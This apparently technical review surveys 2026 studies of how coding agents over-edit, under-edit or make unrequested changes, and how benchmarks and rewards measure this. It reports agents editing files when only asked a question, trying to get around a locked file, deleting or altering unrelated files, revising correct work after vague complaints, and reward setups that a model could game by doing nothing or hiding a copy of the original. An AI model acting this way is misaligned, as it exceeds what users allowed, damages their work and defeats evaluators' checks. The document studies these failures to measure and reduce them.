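The abstain-or-fix prompt still does best if partly fixed code counts for a third of the score. GPT-5.4 mini would average 52.3 with that prompt and 42.2 with only the issue text, while the null action would average 33.3. The abstain-or-fix prompt keeps its lead mainly because the model fixed so few of the partly fixed programs under either prompt. But the average counts every wrong result equally. The abstain-or-fix prompt tells the agent to report that the bug is gone, so when the agent is wrong, somebody may close the report and stop looking.

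### Older and newer models

In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran a similar test on Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. Mehta applied the developers' patches to ten SWE-bench Verified tasks, then ran each model five times per task. The models edited the already correct code in 60% to 90% of runs. GPT-5 stopped without submitting a change in 40% of its runs, the most of any model.

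Mehta borrows two terms from medical testing. Sensitivity is how often an agent fixes a bug that exists, and specificity is how often it recognises that there is nothing to fix. On 50 ordinary tasks, GPT-5 submitted a patch every time and resolved 44%. Averaging that with its 40% specificity would give a combined score of 42, below the null action's 50. Gemini 3.1 Pro resolved 50% and Llama 4 resolved 18%. Neither left the code alone more than 40% of the time, so they could have scored at most 45 and 29 respectively.

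These figures are rough because the sample has only ten tasks and Mehta counts any submitted patch as a needless edit, even one that only adds a test. FixedBench allows added tests, and Sonnet 4.6 added one in 69.2% of the runs where it correctly left the code alone. If those tests stayed in the final patches, Mehta's rule would cut Sonnet 4.6's correct abstention rate from 65% to about 20%.

In November 2026, *Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1. Each model reviewed 30 proposed code changes, five times each. Wynter had planted defects in 25 of the changes, such as a component that broke the project's rules about which parts may depend on which. The other five were correct. The models had to check each change against the project's conventions and fix any problems. They also worked with CodeAssure, a commercial checker that lists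 rule violations and their locations.

In the next table, a defect counts as repaired only if the code still compiles and keeps its feature. The combined scores are calculated from the other two columns.

| Agent | Correct changes left alone | Defective changes repaired | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null action | 100% | 0% | 50 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 36% | 26% | 31 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 46% | 23 |
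| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 45% | 22 |
| Haiku 4.5 with checker | 100% | 69% | 84 |
| Sonnet 5.5 with checker | 100% | 90% | 95 |
| Fable 5.1 with checker | 100% | 93% | 96 |

Without the checker, the two newer and larger models changed every correct proposal, and Fable 5.1 deleted the new feature in five of its 25 runs. All three models scored far below the score for making no change.

The instructions explain at least part of this. A model told to review a change and fix any problems has some reason to think that problems exist, and these models were not told that the change might be fine. They also had no tools for compiling code or running tests, so they could not easily confirm that the change worked. The sample included only five correct changes, all written for research, and some of the edits that Wynter counts as unnecessary may have been harmless improvements.

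The perfect abstention with the checker is weak evidence of the models' judgement, because Wynter told those agents to fix whatever the checker had found, and it had found nothing in the correct changes. Wynter points out that the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the findings from the effect of the different instructions. Wynter's company develops the checker. When GitHub Copilot reviewed the changes instead, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5.5 each edited correct code in 12 of 15 runs, because Copilot's comments gave them something to act on.

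### Mistaken complaints about correct work

A user can also ask for an unnecessary change by complaining about correct work. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, studied this with Google's Gemini models in October 2026. In one experiment, a simulated user told a coding agent that its work was wrong without naming anything that failed. Gemini 3.5 Flash, 3.6 Flash, 3.8 Flash and 4.0 Argon edited the code after 56% to 80% of these mistaken complaints.

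Most of the edits broke nothing that Bui's tests could detect. Gemini 4.0 Argon edited after 57.9% of the complaints but broke a working requirement after 7.9%. Counting edits therefore makes the problem look about seven times as large as counting broken requirements does. The edit count includes harmless changes, which still take time to review, while the count of broken requirements misses damage that the tests don't cover.

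Bui's remedy is to have the agent write down its main claims, the checks behind them and its confidence in each before it reads the user's reply. If the complaint is vague and the agent was confident, it keeps the work and asks what failed. If the complaint is specific, the agent checks it. This lowered the rate of needless edits to between 23% and 50%.

Bui also ran the experiment on professional reports and calculations. Each of five Gemini models received complaints about 20 finished pieces of work. Fifteen of the pieces were correct and the complaints about them were mistaken. The other five had a real fault that the complaint identified. Bui measures success with balanced accuracy, which is the same as the combined score.

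| Method | Correct work kept | Faulty work fixed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring every complaint | 100% | 0% | 50 |
| Standard agent | 45% | 96% | 71 |
| Writing the record after reading the complaint | 55% | 96% | 75 |
| Writing the record before reading the complaint | 88% | 92% | 90 |

Three quarters of the reports were correct to begin with, so an agent that ignored every complaint would have finished with 75% correct. The standard agents finished with only 58%, while the agents that wrote the record first finished with 89%. But the standard agent scores well above one that ignores every complaint on balanced accuracy, which gives the five faulty reports as much total weight as the 15 correct ones. Which measure is the better guide for a particular user depends on how many of that user's complaints are justified.

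Individual models differed widely from the averages. Gemini 3.5 Flash spoiled all 15 correct reports, while 4.0 Argon spoiled none, even without the record. Argon did worse on code, where it made needless edits after more than half of the mistaken complaints.

Telling an agent to resist pressure to change its answer works less well. On exam questions where half the users' hints were wrong, firmer instructions made the models reject more of the wrong hints but also more of the right ones. The abstain-or-fix prompt had a similar side effect on partly fixed code.

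### When the user only asks a question

Sometimes the user has not asked for a change. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (November 2026), Lim and Neo tested how often coding agents respond to a question by editing files. The audit covered Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra.

Lim and Neo took 100 real sessions in which programmers used Claude Code on public projects, cut each one off partway through, and had the model under test take over as the agent. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, played the user and supplied the results of the agent's commands for up to three further exchanges. As the user, it only asked questions, such as how to deploy the program, why something was slow, or whether there was a better way to write a function.

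DeepSeek V4 Flash also judged the results. The agent could read files, search, run tests and show proposed code in its reply without penalty. Creating, changing or deleting a file counted against it, as did installing software or publishing anything, unless an earlier request in the session still covered the action. Without such a request, a change counted even if it was small, correct or clearly explained afterwards.

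Kimi K3 acted without a request in 31 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. In one session, the user asked Kimi K3 why it had silently ignored a failure and whether its approach would create a duplicate task. Kimi K3 agreed with the criticism and edited three files. In another, the user asked DeepSeek V4 Pro how feasible a feature would be, and it replied, "It's fully feasible — I've implemented it locally."

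A person who checked ten verdicts agreed with seven. In the other three, the agent had edited only comments or documents, which the judge counted as changes and the person did not. Lim and Neo kept the judge's stricter rule because a user who asks a question may not want any file to change. FixedBench would not count most such edits, so its rates are not comparable with the audit's.

An agent that never edits would get a perfect score on this audit, because it has no matching sessions in which the user asks for the change. GPT-5.6 Terra's 6% could therefore reflect good judgement or a general reluctance to act. Reluctance is unlikely, given its behavior in another part of the audit, where the user requested a change and the file turned out to be locked. GPT-5.6 Terra tried to get around the lock in 94 of 100 sessions, more than either of the other models. A direct test would continue each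 session twice, once with "Is there a better way to write this?" and once with "Please rewrite this", and score the model on both.

The sessions need to be realistic because a model that suspects a test may behave more carefully. Lim and Neo had a judge compare transcripts with other real sessions and pick the more realistic one. It picked the continued sessions 42% of the time and the original sessions they came from 43% of the time. In the 900 sessions of the full audit, no model said outright that it was being tested, but five voiced some suspicion. However, the judge and the simulated user come from the same family as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which could have affected that model's result.

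### Is training the cause?

Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that action bias comes from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for good results. Nearly all the coding tasks at this stage require a change. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues more broadly that training, benchmarks and product metrics all favour agents that proceed over agents that pause. According to Lim and Neo, Moonshot, which developed Kimi K3, has speculated that training on long tasks made the model too proactive.

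*SWE-Master* (2026) describes training coding agents with a reward that could encourage them to guess. A patch earns 1 if it passes both groups of SWE-bench-style tests, those for the bug and those for existing behavior, and 0 otherwise, so a wrong patch earns no less than leaving the bug in place.

Correcting this would require adding some already fixed bugs to the training tasks and making the reward depend on whether the agent changed anything. All the tests pass on fixed code, so if the reward depended only on the tests, an agent that made a pointless edit without breaking a test would earn 1, the same as an agent that left the code alone.

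The explanation is plausible, but none of the tests of fixed code varied how a model was trained, and some results don't fit a simple bias toward editing. Given only the issue text, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini left more than 70% of the partly fixed programs unchanged, although those programs still needed work. The models may instead rely on any apparent evidence of whether the code works, such as a bug report or a recent commit that seems to have fixed the bug. ETH SRI Lab also found that the models' ranking on fixed code matched their ranking on willingness to challenge nonsensical requests more closely than it matched their ranking on coding ability. This suggests that models accept users' assumptions, which training could encourage without specifically favoring edits.

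Related experiments show that rewards can push a model toward making edits or toward making none. *Progressive Agent Skill Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model to maintain a library of written instructions for other agents, with "no edit" as one of its options. When the researchers removed one part of the reward, the model chose "no edit" most of the time, and agents using the library saw their pass rate on customer-service tasks fall from 55.8% to 46.7%. Removing the "no edit" option also lowered scores, because the model had to make changes that did not help.

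In *Turbo Harness* (2026), a model adjusts the software that surrounds an AI agent, and it can answer that no patch is needed. On several benchmarks the researchers subtracted 0.05 from the reward for that answer to encourage the model to try edits. Suppose the agent succeeds 60% of the time with the unmodified software, and success earns a reward of 1. An edit that lowers the success rate to 58% then earns a higher average reward than leaving the software alone.

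Microsoft trained the Copilot editing model with rewards for correctly making no edit. This comes closer to testing the explanation, but Microsoft did not train a second model without the no-edit tasks for comparison.

A proper experiment would train several copies of one model on the same issues, varying only the share already fixed, from none to perhaps half, and rewarding the copies for leaving those programs unchanged. If training on tasks that always need a change causes action bias, needless edits should become rarer as that share rises. The experiment would also need to test the copies on partly fixed code, with and without the version history. A copy that had learned to check the program would leave fully fixed programs alone and repair the partly fixed ones, whereas a copy that had only learned to trust a recent commit would leave both unchanged.

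## Measuring edits that go too far or stop short

An agent that is right to edit a file can still change too much or too little of it. It may add 60 lines of input checks to a one-character bug fix, or correct a figure in a paper's abstract but leave an outdated claim in the conclusion. Tests often miss both faults, so several teams also measure how large an edit is or how much it disturbs the rest of the file. Used alone, any such measure gives a perfect score to an agent that changes nothing.

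### Excess edit distance

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one version into another. Zhu, Lim and Kan count it in tokens, such as names, operators and punctuation marks. They ignore comments and formatting, and divide by the length of the longer version. The result, d, runs from 0 for identical programs to 1 for completely different ones. They then subtract the size of the known fix:

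Excess edit distance = d(output, source) − d(reference, source)

A repair the same size as the reference has an excess of 0, and a larger one has a positive excess. For the null action, d(output, source) is 0, so the excess is −d(reference, source), which is negative whenever the source needs an edit.

Suppose a 100-token function has one wrong token:

| What the agent did | Tests | d(output, source) | Excess edit distance |
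|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Fail | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Fixed the wrong token | Pass | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Changed a correct token instead | Fail | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Fixed the wrong token and changed 20 others | Pass | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Fixed the wrong token and added 100 | Pass | 0.51 | 0.50 |

If a lower excess is better, doing nothing ranks first, and breaking a second token ties with the perfect repair. Zhu, Lim and Kan count only repairs that pass the tests. Doing nothing then has a pass rate of zero, and its average excess is undefined because it has no passing repairs to average.

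### How much frontier models over-edit

To get fixes of known size, Zhu, Lim and Kan took 400 Python functions from BigCodeBench, a collection of programming tasks with solutions and tests. They planted one or two bugs in each function, for example by changing "<" to "<=" or shifting a list index by one, and kept only the functions that then failed their tests. The functions average about ten lines. Half of the fixes change a single token, and none changes more than two lines.

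The average fix has a distance of 0.017, so if failures counted, an agent that returned every function unchanged would have an average excess of −0.017. The passing repairs from frontier models had an average excess of 0.195, or about 20 needless token changes in a 100-token function.

In that experiment, Zhu, Lim and Kan asked the models to fix and complete the function. In a second version, they added "but keep as much of the original code as possible". The average excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and the pass rate rose by 2.3 percentage points. The repairs also added 26.6% less cognitive complexity, a measure of how much branching and nesting a reader has to follow. The excess fell in all 50 model settings they tested, and the pass rate rose in 40.

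When instructed to preserve code, the models fixed slightly more bugs while changing less code. The higher pass rate matters because the instruction could also have led them to leave more bugs unfixed. The set of passing repairs differed a little between the two prompts, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain such a consistent drop in the amount of code changed.

Models varied widely in how much they over-edited. GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort passed 82.3% of the tasks with the first prompt, but its average excess of 0.299 was more than four times that of Claude Opus 4.7. The added instruction cut GPT-5.5's excess to 0.159 and hardly changed Opus 4.7's, which was already low. More reasoning reduced over-editing in some models and increased it in others. Larger models did not consistently over-edit less. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family, excess rose from 0.108 for the 14-billion-parameter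 model to 0.127 for the 32-billion-parameter one.

### What the extra code does

Three developers with five to ten years' experience compared 100 pairs of passing repairs without knowing which model had written them. Where a majority had a preference, it found the repair with lower excess easier to review in 94.8% of pairs and more faithful to the original in 96.9%. Cognitive complexity matched the majority's choices less often, in 72.7% of pairs for ease of review and 69.2% for faithfulness.

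This result supports edit distance in general more than it supports subtracting the size of the reference fix, as the formula does. Both repairs in a pair start from the same buggy function, so the subtraction lowers both scores equally and can't change which is smaller. It matters when an evaluator averages over tasks that need fixes of different sizes.

Zhu, Lim and Kan also had GPT-5.5 classify 530 passing repairs with an excess of at least 0.5. A repair could belong to several categories:

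| Type of over-editing | Share of large repairs | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive additions | 64.2% | Added broad input checks or fallbacks |
| Rewritten data flow | 63.2% | Solved the task again instead of patching the bug |
| Changed behaviour | 34.7% | Altered the function's outputs or side effects |
| Extra features | 23.6% | Added extras such as plots or reports |
| Backup resources | 3.2% | Added substitute resources or fixed data |

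Changed behaviour is the most worrying type, because other code may depend on the old outputs and all these repairs had passed their tests. It is also the least certain type. Five models labelled the same sample of repairs and agreed only moderately on which ones changed behaviour (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement), but they agreed well on the other four types.

### Training a model to make smaller edits

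An instruction has to be repeated in every request, so Zhu, Lim and Kan also tried to train the habit into Qwen3-4B, a small open model. In their reinforcement learning experiment, the model attempted each repair 16 times and received this reward:

If the tests pass: reward = 0.1 − excess edit distance

If the tests fail: reward = −0.2

A minimal repair earns 0.1. Doing nothing leaves the bug in place and fails the tests, so it earns −0.2 despite its negative excess. If an attempt passes with probability p, its expected reward is:

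−0.2 + p × (0.3 − excess)

Any attempt with an excess below 0.3 therefore has a higher expected reward than doing nothing, however unlikely it is to work. The break-even probability is zero, because a wrong edit is penalized no more than a missing one.

A working repair with an excess above 0.3 scores lower than the broken original. At an excess of 0.4, for example, it scores −0.3. The training method compares attempts at the same program, so if 15 attempts fail and one works with an excess of 0.4, it discourages the one that works. Penalizing excess this heavily is defensible when every bug has a known fix of a few tokens, but it would be a poor rule for bugs that need a redesign.

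Zhu, Lim and Kan compared reinforcement learning with three other methods. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates the reference fixes. The second trained the model to imitate its own smallest working repairs, and the third trained it to prefer its smallest working repair to its largest. The table shows results on 20 kinds of bug that did not occur in training. The last column is calculated from the other two, using the reward above.

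| Training method | Pass rate | Excess among passing repairs | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating reference fixes | 45.8% | −0.008 | −0.059 |
| Imitating its own smallest repairs | 78.0% | 0.107 | −0.049 |
| Preferring smaller repairs | 78.7% | 0.092 | −0.036 |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.2% | 0.050 | −0.005 |
| Null action | 0% | – | −0.200 |

The supervised model, which was trained to imitate reference fixes, has the lowest excess, but that figure covers only the 45.8% of its repairs that passed. It had learned to undo the kinds of bug it saw in training, where it passed 93.2% of the time, but it failed more than half the time on new kinds. Including the failures moves it from first place to last among the trained models. The reward column favours the model trained on that reward, but the supervised model is also much worse on pass rate alone.

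Its excess is below zero because 21.3% of its passing repairs changed fewer tokens than the reference. Some of these may have been shorter fixes, but others may have left a planted bug in place, since the programs contained up to ten planted changes and the tests may not have caught every one. Counting only passing repairs excludes cases where the agent does nothing, but an agent can still appear to avoid unnecessary edits by leaving out a necessary change that no test covers.

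Imitating reference fixes lowered the model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, from 32.6% to 17.7%, while reinforcement learning didn't harm its general coding ability. The benefit of reinforcement learning also carried over to real Java bugs from the Defects4J collection, where excess editing fell from 0.114 to 0.060. But the model fixed only about 7% of those bugs before and after training, so the comparison covers few repairs.

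### Scoring lines and bugs separately

Dropping failed repairs also drops partial successes. If a program has four bugs and an agent neatly fixes three, the tests fail and the excess ignores its work. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) gives credit for such repairs with two measures:

Edit-level precision = changed lines that the fixes needed / all changed lines

Bug-level recall = bugs fixed / bugs planted

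To decide whether the agent fixed a particular bug, the scorer applies the agent's edits near that bug and the reference fixes for all the other bugs, then runs the tests. This way, a bad repair elsewhere can't cause a good one to fail. The scorer also gives credit for a line or two beyond the reference fix if the repair needs them.

Ignoring the tolerance, suppose a program has two one-line bugs. An agent that changes ten lines and fixes both bugs has 20% precision and 100% recall. An agent that changes one line and fixes one bug has 100% precision and 50% recall. The null action has zero recall and undefined precision, so precision can be misleading unless it is read alongside recall.

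The table shows results on 484 programs with longer bugs, some from real software projects:

| System | Programs passing all tests | Edit-level precision | Bug-level recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.1% | 77.8% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.3% | 60.9% | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.8% | 77.8% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 68.6% | 37.1% | 59.1% |
| Null action | 0% | Undefined | 0% |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 fixed almost the same share of bugs. GPT-5.5 is clearly better when judged by tests alone but clearly worse on precision, so a developer who relies on tests might choose it, while one who reviews every line might reasonably choose Opus 4.7.

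The main results come from prompts that asked for minimal edits. Without that request, Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision fell by 40 percentage points and GPT-5.1-Codex's dropped below 20%. Letting models try again after a failure, with or without test results, raised pass rates but did not improve precision. Claude Code, which could see the tests and their output, reached about 50% precision.

Precision agreed fairly well with experienced programmers' ratings of how targeted a repair was, with a Spearman correlation of 0.72. Recall can be too low when an agent restructures a program, because the scorer may be unable to match its edits to individual bugs. Recall was below 100% in 16.5% of the passing repairs that the researchers examined for imperfect scores. Most of these were correct programs with extensive rewriting, and in a fifth of them the bug had more than one minimal fix.

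### Tests that ignore the rest of the file

Most requests from real programmers, unlike planted bugs, have no known fix, so benchmarks built from such requests rely on tests. *Edit, But Verify* (Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur, 2026) checked what those tests cover. Among more than 150 coding benchmarks, it found only two that use instructions written by people, cover general editing and grade the result with tests: CanItEdit, with 105 handwritten tasks, and EDIT-Bench, with 108 tasks from programmers' everyday work.

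The tests could be run on a working solution for 91 of the EDIT-Bench tasks. On 39 of these, the tests executed less than 75% of the edited lines. Of those 39 test sets, 59% would not detect an unwanted change outside the part the user had asked about. One task asks for dropout layers, which randomly switch off parts of a neural network during training. The tests count the dropout layers, so a model could add them, silently change the size of the network's filters and still pass.

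Tests with low coverage can still be carefully designed. On most of the 39 tasks, the tests check the program's text or its final result instead of running every edited line. These checks confirm what the edit added, but they can miss changes to the rest of the program. On another task, five of the 12 best models made this kind of change. Asked to add a method that saves a table, they also deleted the existing method that prints it.

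CanItEdit has stronger tests, which run nearly every line of the reference solutions. Its developers also confirmed that the tests fail on the original code and pass on the edited version, so the null action fails. EDIT-Bench was released without such a check or reference solutions, so anyone using it would have to run the tests on the unedited files to find its null baseline.

### Unrequested changes across a project

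An agent with access to a whole project can do damage far from the requested edit. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, tested four kinds of agent software on tasks such as writing a function, moving it to another file or running it. They measured 11 kinds of misbehaviour, including these unrequested changes:

| Unrequested change | Highest rate | Agent and task |
|---|---|---|
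| Changing text the user had supplied | 59.3% | OpenHands with GPT-5, writing functions |
| Creating files | 79.0% | Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, running or testing functions |
| Modifying unrelated files | 30.0% | OpenHands with Gemini 2.5 Flash, running or testing functions |
| Deleting files | 24.0% | smolagents with GPT-5, managing files |

On the writing tasks, the first row counts only changes to the docstring, the description inside a function, so it doesn't mean that OpenHands damaged working code 59% of the time. Many of the new files were test scripts or drafts the agent left behind. Modifying unrelated files is harder to excuse, since the agent only had to run or test a function. The models date from 2025, so current agents may behave differently.

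An agent that does nothing scores surprisingly well on the benchmark's summary score, the average of the 11 misbehaviour rates. It would fail to read the necessary files and complete the task, but it would commit none of the other nine kinds of misbehaviour, so its average would be 2/11, or 18.2%. When the task was to run or test a function, Claude Code averaged 18.95%, slightly worse than doing nothing, even though it failed to complete the task in only 0.5% of cases.

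A change to an agent can lower its average misbehaviour while causing it to complete fewer tasks. Do and colleagues gave smolagents, running Gemini 2.5 Flash, five special-purpose tools, such as one that can modify only a single function. Its average misbehaviour fell from 12.8% to 10.5%, but the share of tasks it failed to complete rose from 32.1% to 52.6%. Part of the improvement could therefore come from doing less work.

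Written rules, such as an instruction to inspect relevant files first, helped even less. They left average misbehaviour nearly unchanged for both smolagents and OpenHands, and both agents failed to complete more tasks. A third method, CODE-KIT, uses another model to choose a few rules and tools for each task. It cut average misbehaviour from 12.8% to 6.1% for smolagents and from 18.2% to 12.3% for OpenHands, and both agents completed more tasks than before. Restricting what an agent can touch seems to work when the remaining tools suit the task.

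These results differ from those of Zhu, Lim and Kan, in whose experiment a single instruction worked. Their models returned one short function and had no other files to change. In a whole project, an agent also has a shell and a general file editor, and can make unrequested changes with either.

### Obeying an outdated instruction

Sometimes an agent rewrites working code because the project's instructions seem to require it. Many projects contain a file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that lists the conventions coding agents should follow. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which this file was out of date. For example, the file might specify "print" messages when all the existing code used a logging system. Xu and Wu then asked two agents to add a feature to each project.

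Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol, rewrote existing code to match the outdated file in 20 of 80 runs. In those 20 runs, it removed a median of 198 lines from nine files, and the projects' original tests then failed in 17. Xu and Wu restored the original test files before running them, so the agent could not pass by rewriting the tests to match its changes.

Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, never rewrote existing code, but it followed the outdated file in 86.4% of the choices it made in new code. It mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 runs. Its edits were smaller, but they left each project with two conventions. Measuring edit size would reveal the difference between the agents but not the fault they shared.

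Xu and Wu then added a sentence to the user's general instructions, telling agents to follow the existing code when it conflicts with the documentation and to report the conflict. The share of choices that followed the existing code rose from 4.2% to 91.4% across both agents. Codex CLI stopped rewriting existing code, and all 160 runs passed the tests.

The experiment includes only projects where the file was wrong. A team that has just adopted a new convention may update the file first and expect agents to apply it from then on. The added sentence would make those agents keep using the old convention. To test whether an agent can tell these cases apart, an evaluator would need matching projects where the file is right and the code is out of date.

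### When the smallest edit leaves a contradiction

A single change can make other parts of a document wrong. If a paper's dataset shrinks from 215 documents to 80, the editor also has to correct any sentence that calls the dataset "medium-scale" or mentions "a few hundred items". *EditPropBench* (Kruthof, 2026) tests whether models make these related corrections, using 122 editing tasks that each change one fact in an artificial research paper. Because a program generated the papers from a list of facts, Kruthof knew which sentences depended on the changed fact. There were about 16 per task on average.

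The benchmark scores three things separately:

- Local edit success is the share of sentences stating the changed fact that the model corrected.
- Edit-ripple adherence is the share of dependent sentences that it corrected.
- The collateral damage rate is the share of unrelated sentences that it damaged.

The null action does no collateral damage but corrects nothing. An agent that changes only the sentences stating the fact makes a very small edit, which succeeds locally and also does no damage. However, its edit-ripple adherence was 0.041. Its excess edit distance, compared with a correct revision of the whole paper, would be negative, like the null action's.

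Most dependent sentences were easy because they repeated the number or used a standard label. The difficult ones used looser wording, such as "neither tiny nor sprawling". The five systems corrected between 14.8% and 70.5% of 461 difficult cases, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest. It corrected about 93% of the easy and difficult sentences combined. But a paper contains almost four difficult cases on average, so even the best system would leave about one outdated claim in each paper.

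When Opus 4.7 wrote a short plan before editing the paper, its score on the difficult cases fell from 70.5% to 55.5%. Kruthof couldn't determine why. The plan may have left out some of the sentences that needed changing, or it may have made the model less likely to change anything outside the plan.

These scores depend heavily on an AI judge that accepts unexpected wording. An automatic search for approved phrases accepted only 30 of the 461 difficult cases, and the judge accepted another 295. With the search alone, Opus 4.7 would have scored 6.5%, and almost all of its valid corrections would have been counted as missed edits. In a small check, the judge agreed closely with an independent person about whether the model had made the change.

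These papers are artificial, but the problem also occurs in real ones. Kruthof had a language model search 199 recent papers about benchmarks and datasets, and it found that 37.2% of them contain claims that depend on a number in this way.

### Small edits that do large damage

The size of an edit can also be a poor guide to its harm. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 in a recipe ruins the dish by altering one character, while reordering the ingredients alters many and does no harm. Laban and colleagues therefore wrote a separate scorer for each of the 52 professional fields in DELEGATE-52. The recipe scorer compares the ingredients, steps and tips with the original, and treats 200 grams and 0.2 kilograms as equal. General similarity measures, including a judgement by GPT 5.4, explained at most 25% of the variation in these specialised scores.

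Damage that looks minor after one task can accumulate. GPT 5.4's documents scored 94.3% after two edits, 71.5% after 20 and below 60% after 100. Longer documents degraded more. After 20 edits, documents that started at about 1,000 tokens scored 91.4%, and those that started at about 10,000 scored 59.9%. The damage from weaker models was mostly deleted content, while the damage from the best models was mostly mistakes in content that remained, which a person skimming would be less likely to notice.

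An early score can also be misleading. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were nearly equal after two edits, at 91.5% and 91.1%, but ended at 48.3% and 64.1%. Tools for editing files and running code did not help the four models tested with them. GPT 5.4's final score was 68.3% with tools and 71.5% without. Even with tools, it often rewrote the whole file instead of changing only the relevant part.

DELEGATE-52 has models make a change and then reverse it, so a model that returned its input unchanged both times would earn a perfect score. Laban and colleagues checked for this and found that models rarely did it. The ten best models made no real attempt in only 1.7% of steps. Even in the lowest-scoring steps, models attempted all or part of the task 82.3% of the time.

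The tasks are also designed to make shortcuts harder. Each instruction has to call for transforming the existing content, for example by splitting a ledger into several files. If an instruction only added material to the end of a document, a model could reverse the edit by cutting the end off.

Neither safeguard would be enough in training, where a model could learn to do nothing, or to keep a spare copy of the original inside the edited document and restore it later. Adding a spare copy would pass a simple check that the first step had changed something. Laban and colleagues suggest rewarding both following the instruction and preserving the content. That would mean grading the intermediate document, such as the split ledger. The round trip was designed to avoid this grading because it requires a separate answer for every task.

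### When a larger edit is better

A large repair is sometimes legitimate, even for a small bug. A reviewer examined 100 of the large passing repairs in the study by Zhu, Lim and Kan. Four cases were unclear. Among the rest, 82.3% contained unnecessary changes and 17.7% were valid alternative fixes. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, a few low-precision repairs fixed real bugs that the reference solutions left unfixed. A high excess is therefore a good reason to inspect a repair, but not enough to reject it.

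Extra input checks are a harder case. A programmer may welcome protection against bad data, particularly in code that handles payments or medical records. But someone has to review the checks, and they may reject input the program used to accept. An agent can offer the checks separately, so the user gets the small fix straight away and can decide about the rest. An evaluator could then score the requested fix on its own and treat the offer as optional.

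The right size for an edit also depends on what the user asked for. Zhu, Lim and Kan limit their measure to local repairs and exclude refactoring and new features, where a broad rewrite may be the purpose of the task. Two good programmers can refactor the same code in very different ways, so scoring a refactor by its distance from one programmer's version would penalise the other's. Combining tests with written criteria, as some refactoring benchmarks do, would be fairer.

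Edit size is then most useful for choosing between outputs that have made every required change. If the formula from the bug-fixing experiment were used as a reward on refactoring tasks, it could favor leaving the code alone over a valid refactoring. A valid refactoring with an excess of 0.4 over the reference would receive −0.3. Leaving the code unrefactored would receive −0.2 if a check detected it, and about 0.1 or more if the original code already passed all the tests.
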